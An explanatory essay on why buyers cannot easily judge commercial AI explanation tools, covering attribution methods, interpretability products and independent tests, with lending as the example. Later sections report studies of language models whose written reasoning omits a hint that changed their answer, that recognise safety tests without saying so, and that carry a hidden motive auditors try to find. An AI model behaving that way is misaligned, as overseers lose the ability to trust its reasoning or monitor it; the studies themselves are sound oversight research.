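# Why commercial AI explanation tools are hard for buyers to judge

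## What is being sold when a company sells AI explanations?

An AI explanation tool is a product or service that states why an AI model produced a particular output, or what the model has learned. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) recounts that MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a substantial component for explaining its advice. Today's models are far harder to understand. A credit model may add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, and a language model uses billions of numerical parameters, so nobody can follow a decision just by inspecting the model. Many explanation tools are therefore separate programs that probe the model and report on its behaviour.

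Suppose a lender buys a tool to explain its model's decisions. The model refuses a loan applicant, and the tool gives three reasons: high existing debt, a short credit history and unstable employment. The loan officer finds them sensible and puts them in a letter to the applicant, but employment played no part in the refusal. Martens and colleagues use nearly this case to illustrate a bad explanation. If the model has no employment data at all, someone could notice the error by reading the list of its inputs. If employment is on the list but made no difference for this applicant, the list won't reveal the error. The applicant cannot see the model and may really have changed jobs twice that year, so the letter may seem right. The lender could use the tool for a decade without anything exposing the mistake.

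### Goods that a buyer cannot judge

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson (1970) distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can judge by inspection before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, which a buyer has to use to judge. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality or fit to the buyer's need the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Car repair is the standard example.

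*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) separates two problems that the term "credence good" has come to cover. In one, the buyer does not know what he needs. A car owner can see whether his car runs, but if it does, he cannot tell whether a small adjustment would have worked as well as the new engine he paid for. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the old part in the trunk. The old part is evidence that the mechanic replaced something, but only an owner who can read the wear on it will learn whether the car needed the replacement.

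Someone who buys organic carrots has the opposite problem. She knows exactly what she wants but cannot tell from the carrots, before or after eating them, whether the farmer grew them organically. Dulleck and colleagues put dolphin-friendly tuna and low-emissions electricity in the same category.

In both cases, much depends on the buyer. A patient with medical training may be able to judge whether she needs an operation, which reduces or removes the credence problem. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study of seven major surgical procedures, in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one than a physician or a physician's relative. The procedures were the same for everyone, but physicians were better able to check whether they or their relatives needed one.

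The buyer of an explanation tool can have both problems at once. Like the car owner, a lender may not know what kind of explanation it needs. Martens and colleagues imagine a refused applicant who receives a ranking of the hundred most important factors, when it would have been more useful to tell her that the system would have accepted her if her income had been $200 higher. The carrot buyer's problem is more serious here, because the tool is sold as giving the system's reasons and the lender cannot tell whether it does. Dulleck and colleagues use the car-repair definition, in which the buyer at least learns afterwards whether the problem is gone. A lender that sends out refusal letters does not learn even that, so applying results from the formal models of credence markets to explanations takes some care.

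### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness, which some sources call fidelity, is the degree to which an explanation describes what drove the model's output. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. The loan officer who nodded at the three reasons was judging plausibility, because he could see only the reasons.

An explanation can be faithful to the model without seeming plausible to readers, or the reverse. Suppose a model gives people lower scores for applying at three in the morning. A faithful explanation would list the hour of the application, which most readers would mistake for a software error. They would not question an unfaithful explanation that listed income instead.

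An explanation can be faithful to a model even when the model is wrong about the world. Martens and colleagues point out that "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy" are different questions, and that even experienced data scientists have trouble keeping them apart. If a model relies on a crude stand-in for what the lender cares about, a faithful explanation will show that stand-in, and the applicant may rightly object to it.

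Not all specialists put faithfulness first when defining a good explanation. Martens and colleagues define it as one that fits the recipient's mental model, or working picture of what is being explained. Taken alone, this definition favours plausibility. But they also list unfaithfulness among the root causes of bad explanations, and describe how a doctor may follow flawed treatment advice because the explanation agrees with what the doctor already believed, even though the model's real basis for the advice does not.

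### Four types of product

**Feature attribution** gives each input a share of the credit for an output. The buyer receives a ranked list or a bar chart showing, for example, how much an applicant's debt counted against her and how much her income counted in her favour.

SHAP, introduced by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee in 2017, is a widely used method of this type. It rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. Each person's share is the average amount the total rises when they join the group, taken over every possible order of joining. SHAP treats the applicant's features as the members of the group and divides the difference between her score and the model's average score among them. If the model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 20 percent and hers at 65, the 45-point difference might split into 25 for debt,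 15 for a short credit history and 8 for low income, minus 3 for a long tenancy. The shares always add up to the whole difference. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the software typically fills it in with values from other applicants. Twenty features can be added in more than two quintillion orders, so the software often estimates the average from a sample.

The SHAP code is free, so a company that charges for attributions is mostly selling the things around the calculation, such as the connection to the customer's model, the record-keeping and the charts. Some sellers of other explanation tools are adding attribution. When Guide Labs, which builds interpretable language models, launched its Clarity platform in June 2026, it listed "input attribution", which links an output to the most relevant parts of the input, among its planned features.

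**Models built to be interpretable** replace the opaque model, so no second program has to examine it. An older example is a credit scorecard, a short table of points that anyone can add up. Clarity applies the idea to a chatbot. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes an invitation-only research preview that runs on the company's own language model, Steerling-8B. The user clicks on a chunk of the answer, and a panel shows the "concepts" the model used to generate it. A second panel shows passages from the training data. The user can also turn a concept up or down and compare the new answer with the old one.

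Guide Labs argues for this approach by criticising the alternative. On its team page, it says that explanations of models trained only for performance are mostly unrelated to how those models decide and can actively mislead. Guide Labs is a seller describing the credence problem in other sellers' goods, and a buyer may fairly ask whether Clarity has the same problem. In the launch demonstration, a question about African fauna brings up the concept "Wildlife". Plant and Guo judge this output by its plausibility, remarking that it "seems to make sense" because one would expect the model to be thinking about wildlife. Buyers have reason to be similarly cautious about the training-data panel. Plant and Guo present it as a way to trace an output to its source, but it displays the training passages most similar to the generated text, which may not have produced it.

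The steering control gives the buyer more evidence, because it allows a small experiment. Plant and Guo asked for a description of a computer scientist and got a male one. When they suppressed the concept "Person-Role Nouns", the new description was gender-neutral, so the concept does affect the wording. They also suggest that a user can now be more confident in the chatbot's ability to support hiring, but the experiment is much weaker evidence for that, because a model can write neutral sentences and still rank women lower.

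**Tools that read a model's internal activity** work on a model the customer already has. The start-up Goodfire sells one such platform, Silico. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire offers to break a customer's model down into interpretable features, so that the customer can see whether a prediction rests on real understanding of, say, biology or on accidental correlations in the data. The platform also runs a "health check" on the model's internal representations, and an AI agent plans and runs experiments on the model and returns the results. Silico is meant for companies that train their own models. A lender that rents its credit model would usually have no access to the internals that such a tool needs.

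**Written reasons from a language model** are the type of explanation most people have seen, since anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. A lender can feed SHAP values to a language model and have it draft the refusal letter. The letter can be no more faithful than those values, and may be less. Alternatively, the language model can make the decision itself and then write an account of its reasons. That account is another output of the same model, and nothing in the procedure ensures that it matches the computation behind the decision. Both methods give the buyer fluent sentences, which are easier to read than a bar chart.

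Written explanations can also describe what a model has learned. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a Goodfire study from November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of single neurons, the small computing units inside a model. They then scored the descriptions, in part by how well each one predicted when its neuron would fire. A low score can show publicly that a description is poor, but a person who opens a refusal letter has no such score to look at.

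### The use decides the class

Whether an explanation tool is a credence good depends on what the buyer uses it for. Martens and colleagues list five purposes for explanations, including justifying individual decisions and improving the model. The buyer's position is very different for these two purposes.

Suppose the lender's engineers find that the model refuses too many self-employed people who later prove good borrowers elsewhere. An explanation tool points them to the income field, where they find that the software records a missing payslip as an income of zero. They correct this, retrain the model and count the errors again. If the errors fall, the tool was worth its price. Used this way, the tool is an experience good, because the buyer can judge its quality after using it.

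Goodfire's advertising suits such buyers. Its *Understand and debug your AI model* reports that a model for designing materials produced about 30 percent more viable candidates after the company gave it feedback from its own internals. It also reports a method that cost about a ninetieth as much per intervention as having a language model judge the outputs, with no loss on standard benchmarks. A customer can check both the number of viable materials and the cost. The count confirms that the intervention worked. The explanation of why it worked could still be wrong, but a buyer who wanted better materials has them. Researchers have moved in the same direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind announced a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering of models towards solving problems directly and measuring progress empirically.

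Even in debugging, buyers can check only part of what they bought. Engineers can repair a fault that a health check reports and see what changes, but if it reports none, they can't tell from the result alone whether the model is sound or the tool missed a fault.

A lender that buys explanations to justify its decisions is much less able to judge them than a buyer who uses them for debugging. An applicant accepts the lender's letter or complains depending on how plausible the reasons seem to her, and the lender has no later check comparable to the error count in debugging. The lender may use the same attribution software for both jobs, and its engineers' good experience with debugging is some evidence that the attributions track the model. But that evidence comes from cases where the engineers found and repaired a fault, and the letters are mostly about other cases.

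### Who buys, who pays and who is affected

In debugging, the company that pays for the tool is usually the one that suffers if the tool is bad. These buyers are often AI developers with expert staff, and they pay well. Silico costs enterprise customers $1,000 per seat per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, and Goodfire's custom research projects can easily run to seven figures. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reported that OpenAI's leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their company's AI had caused security breaches. Like a physician who needs an operation, a buyer of that kind can check much of what it is told.

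When an explanation is used to justify a decision, the buyer, the reader and the affected person are different people. In lending, the lender chooses the tool and pays for it, and the loan officer, and perhaps a regulator, reads the output. The affected person is the applicant, whom the model's decision is about, and she bears most of the harm if the reasons are false. She may spend a year steadying her employment record when her debt was the obstacle. She also sees only what the lender chooses to send. Martens and colleagues describe a bank that refuses a loan to a woman who would have got it had she been a man. The bank withholds that explanation and gives her another that is also true of the model, about income, job tenure and the size of the loan.

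The old rule for goods of doubtful quality is *caveat emptor*, or "let the buyer beware". It assumes that the person at risk is the buyer, who can ask for a demonstration, bargain over the price or go to another shop. But the applicant bought nothing, has no contract with the company that made the tool, and often does not know the company exists.

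## Why is it hard to tell whether an explanation is true to the model?

Neither the applicant nor the lender can check the reasons in a refusal letter. Why the lender can't is less obvious, since it owns the model and can run it as often as it likes.

The lender can check the model's predictions after a few years by seeing which borrowers repaid, but it has no such record for explanations. Even if it printed every step of the arithmetic that led from the applicant's file to a 65 percent risk of default, no single line would show that debt added 25 points. An explanation tool reduces those thousands of small operations to a few reasons, and there is more than one way to do that. If the lender already had a trusted list of the real reasons to check the tool against, it wouldn't need the tool. Researchers sometimes plant a known fault in a model to see whether a tool finds it, but the lender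 has no known answer like that for its own model.

Two sensible definitions of how much an input mattered can give different results, even for a model simple enough to understand at a glance.

### Two correct explanations of one model

Suppose a model has two inputs and its output equals the first: f(x1, x2) = x1. Among the lender's applicants, x2 always equals x1, perhaps because the database holds the same figure in two columns. The average output is 0. Our applicant has x1 = x2 = 1, so her output is 1, and the explanation must divide the difference of 1 between the two inputs.

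The Shapley rule averages over the orders in which inputs can join a group, so the software needs a value for each group of inputs. That value is the model's expected output when only those inputs are known. The software can fill in an unknown input with values from randomly chosen applicants, which breaks the link between the known and unknown inputs. Or it can use values only from applicants who match the known inputs, which preserves the link.

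| Known inputs | Expected output, link broken | Expected output, link respected |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ in one row. If the software sets x2 = 1 and draws x1 at random, the output averages 0. If it accounts for the link between the two, every applicant with x2 = 1 also has x1 = 1, so the expected output is 1.

If the link is broken, x1 raises the output from 0 to 1 whether it is added first or second, and x2 adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives x1 a share of (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and x2 a share of (0 + 0)/2 = 0. If the link is kept, whichever input is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each input gets a share of (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2.

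Both pairs add up to 1, as they should, and neither is wrong. The shares of 1 and 0 describe the code, which never reads x2. The equal shares describe which inputs carry the information in the score, and x2 carries all of it. An engineer looking for a bug needs the first pair. The choice is harder if x1 is a rating of the applicant's postcode, x2 records her ethnic group, and the two are almost perfectly correlated. A chart that ignores the correlation gives ethnic group a zero, while one that accounts for it gives ethnic group about half the credit, even though the model never uses that column. Someone looking for discrimination by proxy might find the second chart more useful. The lender cannot tell from the bars which convention the software used.

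Breaking the link also causes a problem that doesn't appear in the toy model. The software has to run the model on combinations that never occur, such as a nineteen-year-old with a fifteen-year mortgage history. The training data contains no such people, so the model's outputs for them may be close to arbitrary, and the explanation averages those outputs in with the rest.

*GRANITE* (2026), which proposes a way to find regions of the data where explanations agree, similarly defines two explanations of the same kind as disagreeing if they differ in how they mask missing inputs or in how they credit inputs that act jointly. In its toy example, dependence between the inputs is enough to make explanations differ even for an input that enters the model purely linearly, with no joint effects.

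### Methods disagree on real models too

In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues gave this the name "the disagreement problem". They compared six attribution methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods put the inputs in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.)

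*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defends the methods against part of this charge. It argues that disagreement is informative only if both methods use the same rule for missing inputs and the same baseline, the reference case they compare the applicant with. In the most common reports of disagreement they don't, so they compute different quantities and "it would be strange if they agreed". This seems right to me as a defence of the mathematics, to the extent that nobody should call either method broken.

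It does not help a lender that bought "the reasons" for its decisions without knowing that there was a quantity to choose.

Results can also shift within a single method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines models that detect floods in satellite radar images. Many methods hide part of an image and record how the output changes, so the attribution depends on what fills the gap. Black is a common filler, but calm water also looks dark on radar, so a blacked-out field may look like a flood. Random sampling adds another source of variation. Martens and colleagues give the example of an approximate SHAP explanation that gives two different sets of important features when run with different random seeds. Larger samples reduce this variation, and it is the easiest of these problems for a buyer to catch, because the buyer can run the same explanation twice.

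A lender might instead compare explanations across models, but a new credit model can make the same decisions as the old one and have different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8 percent of the pairs, at least one of the three most important features differed, and in 8 percent the two models had none of the three in common. On census data, the top three features differed between a tree-based model and a logistic regression in 99.5 percent of 200 cases. In some of these, sex was among the top three for the regression but not for the trees, so a fairness audit would flag one model and not the other.

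This disagreement reflects real differences between the models, so both explanations may be faithful. Buyers therefore can't judge whether the tool has described the new model correctly by whether the reasons it gives are familiar.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves this point as a theorem, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified the proof. Suppose two inputs are closely correlated, and training can produce two about equally good models, one relying more on the first input and the other on the second. No ranking of the inputs by importance can then be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking must put a different input first for each model, a stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete ranking must put one of the two inputs above the other. A lender that retrains its model every quarter may therefore have to choose between giving reasons that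 change while its decisions barely do and reporting the two inputs as tied.

### What the usual tests can miss

If experts cannot agree on a definition, they might still agree on a test. The most common is the deletion test, in which the tester removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. If the explanation identified the inputs that mattered, the output should change a lot.

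But the tester has to replace the removed input with something, which raises the same choice as in the two-column example. If the tester replaces x1 with a random applicant's value, the output falls from 1 to 0 on average, while replacing x2 the same way changes nothing. The explanation with shares of 1 and 0 then scores better. If the tester instead uses the value that the other column implies, the output stays at 1 whichever input is removed. The two inputs then appear equally important, which fits the other explanation better. Two competent testers could therefore rank the same two tools in opposite orders.

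Deletion tests can also miss inputs that matter when any one of them is enough to produce the output. For example, a model might refuse anyone with either a recent default or a court judgment. If an applicant has both, deleting either one leaves the refusal in place. A tester who removes one input at a time would conclude that neither mattered, even though together they are the whole reason for the refusal. Removing inputs in groups solves this case, but twenty inputs have more than a million possible groups. And when the output does change, the cause may be that the altered file is unusual rather than that the deleted information mattered.

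In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different kind of test for methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a model's output. They replaced the model's parameters with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned, and ran the explanation method again. Some popular methods produced nearly the same picture. Those pictures had looked convincing because they traced the object's outlines, much as a simple edge detector would. Viewers expect a bird classifier to rely on the part of the image that shows the bird.

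A method that fails this randomisation test is seriously flawed as a way to explain what a model learned. Passing is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the explanation depends on the model somehow. An explanation can change whenever the model changes and still be wrong each time. The test is also of a method in general, while the lender needs to know about one letter.

### An impossibility theorem

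*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) shows that an attribution may not answer the reader's question even when the lender has settled on a definition and the software computes it exactly.

Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output:

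φ1 + φ2 + … + φp = f(x) − E[f(X)]

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, it gives each input the attribution that input would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference case to the actual one.

Suppose a model uses only income to score applicants. Completeness then requires income's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If she earns $50,000, her approval score is 0.6 and the average is 0.5, income gets +0.1. Two models can both produce these scores even if the score rises with income around $50,000 in one and falls in the other, because the scores of people who earn far more or far less can keep the average at 0.5. Income gets +0.1 in both models, so she cannot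 tell from that number alone whether a raise would help or hurt her.

The general result concerns anyone who uses an attribution to decide between two claims about how the model behaves near a given case, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". Sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed rates of getting the answer right when one claim or the other is true. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

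specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than a coin flip can achieve.

The theorem holds under three conditions. First, the reference population must include cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as almost any dataset does. Second, the range of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with freely chosen behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe their behaviour correctly. The paper states the condition for functions made of straight pieces. The output of a credit model built from decision trees changes in steps instead, but the income example works just as well with steps. Third, the user must have no information beyond the attribution.

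An explanation method might work on the models people actually train even if it can't be guaranteed to work on every possible model. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first drew random models from a family of one-input curves too simple for the main theorem to apply. For a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. Then they trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They found the true answer by moving one input up and down within a tenth of its range and recording the network's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at telling which direction would raise the output and whether the input mattered locally at all.

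Simpler methods sometimes did better. The gradient, the slope of the output at the applicant's own data, is perfectly accurate about sufficiently small changes. On tables of data, the gradient and two similar local methods could outperform SHAP. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

Attributions cause harm in practice when people misread them, which is easy to do. A positive attribution does not mean that increasing the input would raise the output, and an attribution of zero does not mean that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. An applicant who reads "high existing debt" and starts paying it down makes a similar inference.

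One way to check an explanation is to run the model many times with different inputs. If a lender wants to know whether $200 more income would have changed an applicant's result, it can add $200 to the income in her file and run the model again. This test is easy and reliable, so lenders can often check the answer to a narrow question. But it doesn't give a general account of why the model refused her, and the applicant can't run it herself.

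A lender or other provider that wants to hide its model's reasons can also make standard explanation tools report harmless ones. The computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg raised this danger in a talk that Jessica Hullman described on a statistics blog.

Von Luxburg was not much more hopeful about honest providers. Shapley values recover a model exactly if each input has its own separate effect. An extended version can handle inputs that act in pairs, triples or larger groups, provided the explanation covers groups as large as any the model uses. But twenty inputs form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so the explanation soon becomes too long to use. The guarantees hold for models simple enough that people could nearly have understood them without an explanation.

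### Reasons in a language model's own words

A language model's written reasons aren't calculated with a Shapley formula, but researchers can test them the same way, by changing the input and looking at the output. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and that of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39 percent.

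This design gives researchers a right answer to check the explanation against, because they planted the cause themselves. But it can only show whether the model left out that one influence. When a model does mention the hint, the rest of its explanation may still be inaccurate. A lender that suspects a particular influence, such as the applicant's name, can run the same experiment, but not for influences that nobody has thought of.

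Those models are old now, and the problem has grown in one respect. When a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, a reader can conclude less from what it does write. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

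### Readings of internal activity

Tools that read a model's internal activity start from its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output, rather than from the model's own account. These numbers are part of the model's actual computation, but someone has to translate them, and specialists disagree about which units to use.

On the older view, a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts, so a single neuron might respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The network could have combined the concepts in many almost equally good ways. Researchers therefore study a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, trained to approximate the network as it would look with the concepts separated. Any error in the approximation carries over into the explanation. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread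 its main evidence. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no easily readable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were readable.

Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability, and offers the essay as a working hypothesis. "Readable" is also partly a judgement of plausibility, because it means that a person can form a clear idea of what a neuron does. There is some evidence that such ideas also help with prediction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what made them fire and what they contributed to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled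 examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models, which would be unlikely if their descriptions were merely pleasing to read.

Explanations in plain English are the easiest for a buyer to use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that produces them. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. This is a little like describing a painting over the telephone to someone who then paints it. If the copy resembles the original, the description must have carried information.

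However, the two copies could in principle develop a private code that carries information outside the plain meaning of the words. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. This made rebuilding only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning.

A more serious problem is that the tool's explanations contain false claims. Its explanation of a passage about Korean historical records included the claim that the passage mentioned a particular chronicle, which it did not. Such errors are easy to catch by reading the passage. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the rebuilding score improved, so a buyer who saw only the score would have thought that the explanations were becoming more truthful. Claims about general themes were more often right than claims about details,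 and so were claims that recurred across neighbouring words. The researchers also removed one claim at a time and measured how much worse the rebuilding became. Removing true claims did more damage on average, but the results were too noisy to settle whether any single claim was true.

These checks all concern claims about the text the model was reading. Buyers want to know about the model's reasoning, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that errors there are harder to detect. One of the tool's main uses is to find signs that a model recognises it is in a safety test but doesn't write this. Such signs appeared 16 percent of the time in a test of destructive coding, though Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. They also appeared on 26 percent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but less than 1 percent of the time in ordinary use of Claude.

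Nobody can check directly whether the model had registered that it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested three predictions. Signs of awareness should be more common in tests than in real use, increase when researchers push the model's activations in the direction associated with being tested, and decrease when they rewrite the test to be more realistic. The results broadly matched the predictions, though several differences in the third experiment were within the noise. This is good evidence that the readings track something real, but it doesn't show that the 26 percent figure is accurate, and the researchers warn against treating it as such. In a blackmail scenario, the tool detected awareness less often than the model stated it outright, apparently because the researchers had sampled only fifty words or word fragments from each long response.

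In other experiments the readings helped to predict or change behaviour:

- Before Claude completed a rhyme about a carrot, the tool's text indicated a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the text to refer to a mouse, converted it back into an activation and added the difference to the model. At sufficient strength, this redirected the rhyme about half the time.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The readings suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers.
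- In an auditing exercise with a model that had a known hidden motive, AI auditors with the tool identified the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time, according to Anthropic. Auditors without it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

The auditing result is a large improvement, but auditors with the tool still failed in at least 85 percent of attempts. The tool's explanations also depended on which layer of the model it was trained on. A version trained on a later layer often mentioned the odd behaviours but not the motive behind them, and a customer who received only that version's explanations would have had no sign that anything was missing.

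Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that tools for translating internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's researchers try to corroborate a reading by other means before they fully trust it. They have the model's parameters and training data to do this, but a lender that rents its model and receives only the text does not.

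## What have independent tests of tools and buyers found?

A lender that owns its model can run several explanation tools on the same refused applicants and compare the reasons they return. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports such a comparison of products from seven companies: Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, and two professors at Stanford's business school published a first version in 2022 and an update in July 2023. At the time of the update, they knew of no other public, independent evaluation of commercial explanation tools under consumer lending rules. JPMorgan Chase, a large lender, was one of the funders.

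### How the researchers tested the tools

One of the three big American credit bureaus supplied records on just over 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The records included missed payments, balances and the length of the credit history. The researchers trained four models to predict whether an applicant would seriously default within two years. Two fairly simple models used 44 inputs, while a collection of decision trees and a larger neural network used 652. The researchers treated an applicant as refused if the predicted risk of default was above 10 percent.

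For each of 3,000 refused applicants, the companies had to name the four inputs that contributed most to the refusal. American refusal letters typically give about that many reasons. Five of the seven companies did this, and the researchers added four versions of their own, built from free software. The bureau made the researchers hide the names of some inputs, so nobody could favour those inputs because they sounded like sensible reasons.

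Nobody knew the true reasons for any refusal, so the researchers measured fidelity (their word for faithfulness) with two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse that applicant too. In the second, they changed the four inputs, where possible in the applicant's favour, and recorded how far the applicant's predicted risk fell. They compared this with the effect of changing four inputs chosen at random, or four closely correlated with the named ones.

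The two tests can give different results when inputs are correlated. For the model that has two identical columns but reads only the first, an explanation that named the second column would pass the look-alike test, because anyone who matches on one column matches on the other. It would fail the other test, because changing the second column alone doesn't change the model's output. Doing well on both tests is therefore more impressive than doing well on only one.

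### How far the tools differed

The differences were large on the two complex models. The table gives the share of look-alikes that the model would have accepted, so lower is better.

| How the tool chose its four reasons | Company tools | Free versions | Look-alikes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest values counting against the applicant | 3 | 1 | 3–6% |
| SHAP, largest values in either direction | 1 | 1 | 15–24% |
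| LIME | 1 | 2 | 20–42% |
| Four inputs picked at random | – | – | 33% |

LIME, another popular attribution method, fits a simple straight-line model to the complex model's outputs for cases close to the applicant, then uses the simple model to estimate the importance of each input. At its worst, LIME did less well than choosing four inputs at random.

The tools ranked in the same order on the second test. Changing the inputs named by the first group of SHAP tools lowered the predicted risk by about four percentage points on average and brought 13 percent of applicants below the threshold for approval. Changing the inputs named by LIME raised the predicted risk by about one point and brought 3 percent below the threshold, compared with 2 percent for random inputs. Some of that rise may come from the test itself, which sometimes moved an input in the wrong direction when it could not move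 it in the right one. But another version of the test that avoided this problem gave qualitatively similar results.

The most telling result for a buyer is the gap between the two kinds of SHAP tool, which start from the same calculation and differ only in how they sort the output. In the earlier SHAP example, a long tenancy counted slightly in the applicant's favour, yet a tool that sorts by size alone would list it as her fourth reason for refusal. With hundreds of inputs, such a tool could fill most of the letter with factors that counted in her favour. This is probably why those tools did badly, although Blattner and colleagues did not isolate the cause. A single line of code can determine how the tool sorts, and a lender that sees only the four reasons could not tell which method it used.

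The tools' results were closer together on the simple models. For the logistic regression, a standard statistical model that lenders have used for decades, the average share of accepted look-alikes was 8 percent for SHAP tools and 18 percent for LIME. Changing the inputs LIME named lowered the risk more than changing those named by the better SHAP group. This is plausible because LIME approximates a model with straight lines. A lender could therefore test a LIME product on its old model, be satisfied, and then get much worse explanations after moving to a more complex one.

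The paid tools were generally no more faithful than the free ones, so these results don't support buying a commercial product to get more faithful explanations.

### Agreement and usefulness

Blattner and colleagues also counted how many of the four reasons any two tools had in common for the same applicant and model. On the complex models, two tools shared 0.7 reasons on average, and even two from the best group shared only 1.8. On the logistic regression, two tools from the best group shared 2.4.

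The researchers think much of this disagreement is harmless, because one tool may cite payments 30 days late while another cites payments 60 days late. When they sorted the inputs into 14 broader families, such as loan balance and credit limit, agreement within the best group rose from 1.8 to about 2.3 out of four. It reached 3.1 when they sorted only by type of loan, but with just four categories, two tools could hardly avoid agreeing. The families therefore explain part of the disagreement. An applicant who got letters from two of the most faithful tools would still often find different reasons.

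A reader might also take the order of the reasons seriously. Four of the companies had built credit models from the same data, and the researchers tested reasons for five of these models. For three of the five, changing the first two reasons lowered the predicted risk more than changing the last two only about half the time, which is about what a random order would produce.

The third property, usability, was whether the output helped someone do what the law was meant to make possible. Six companies tried to find each refused applicant a realistic route to approval within a year. Some used trial and error, and others used a formal search for the smallest sufficient change. On the complex models, the suggested changes often failed to reverse the refusal unless the applicant changed many things or changed a few by implausible amounts. The tools may not be at fault. In a model with 652 inputs,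 no four may matter very much, so a letter with four faithful reasons can still leave out most of the explanation for a refusal. Even for the best tool in the fidelity test, changing the four named inputs won approval for only 15 percent of applicants.

Lenders also use explanation tools to look for discrimination. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper from the same project, reports that when companies recommended dropping the inputs their tools had linked most strongly to racial disparities, doing so made the models less accurate, often substantially, and no less discriminatory. Automated searches that built and compared many alternative models did much better. A lender can check this sort of advice by measuring disparities before and after the change, so here the tool behaves like an experience good.

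### What a lender could do with the results

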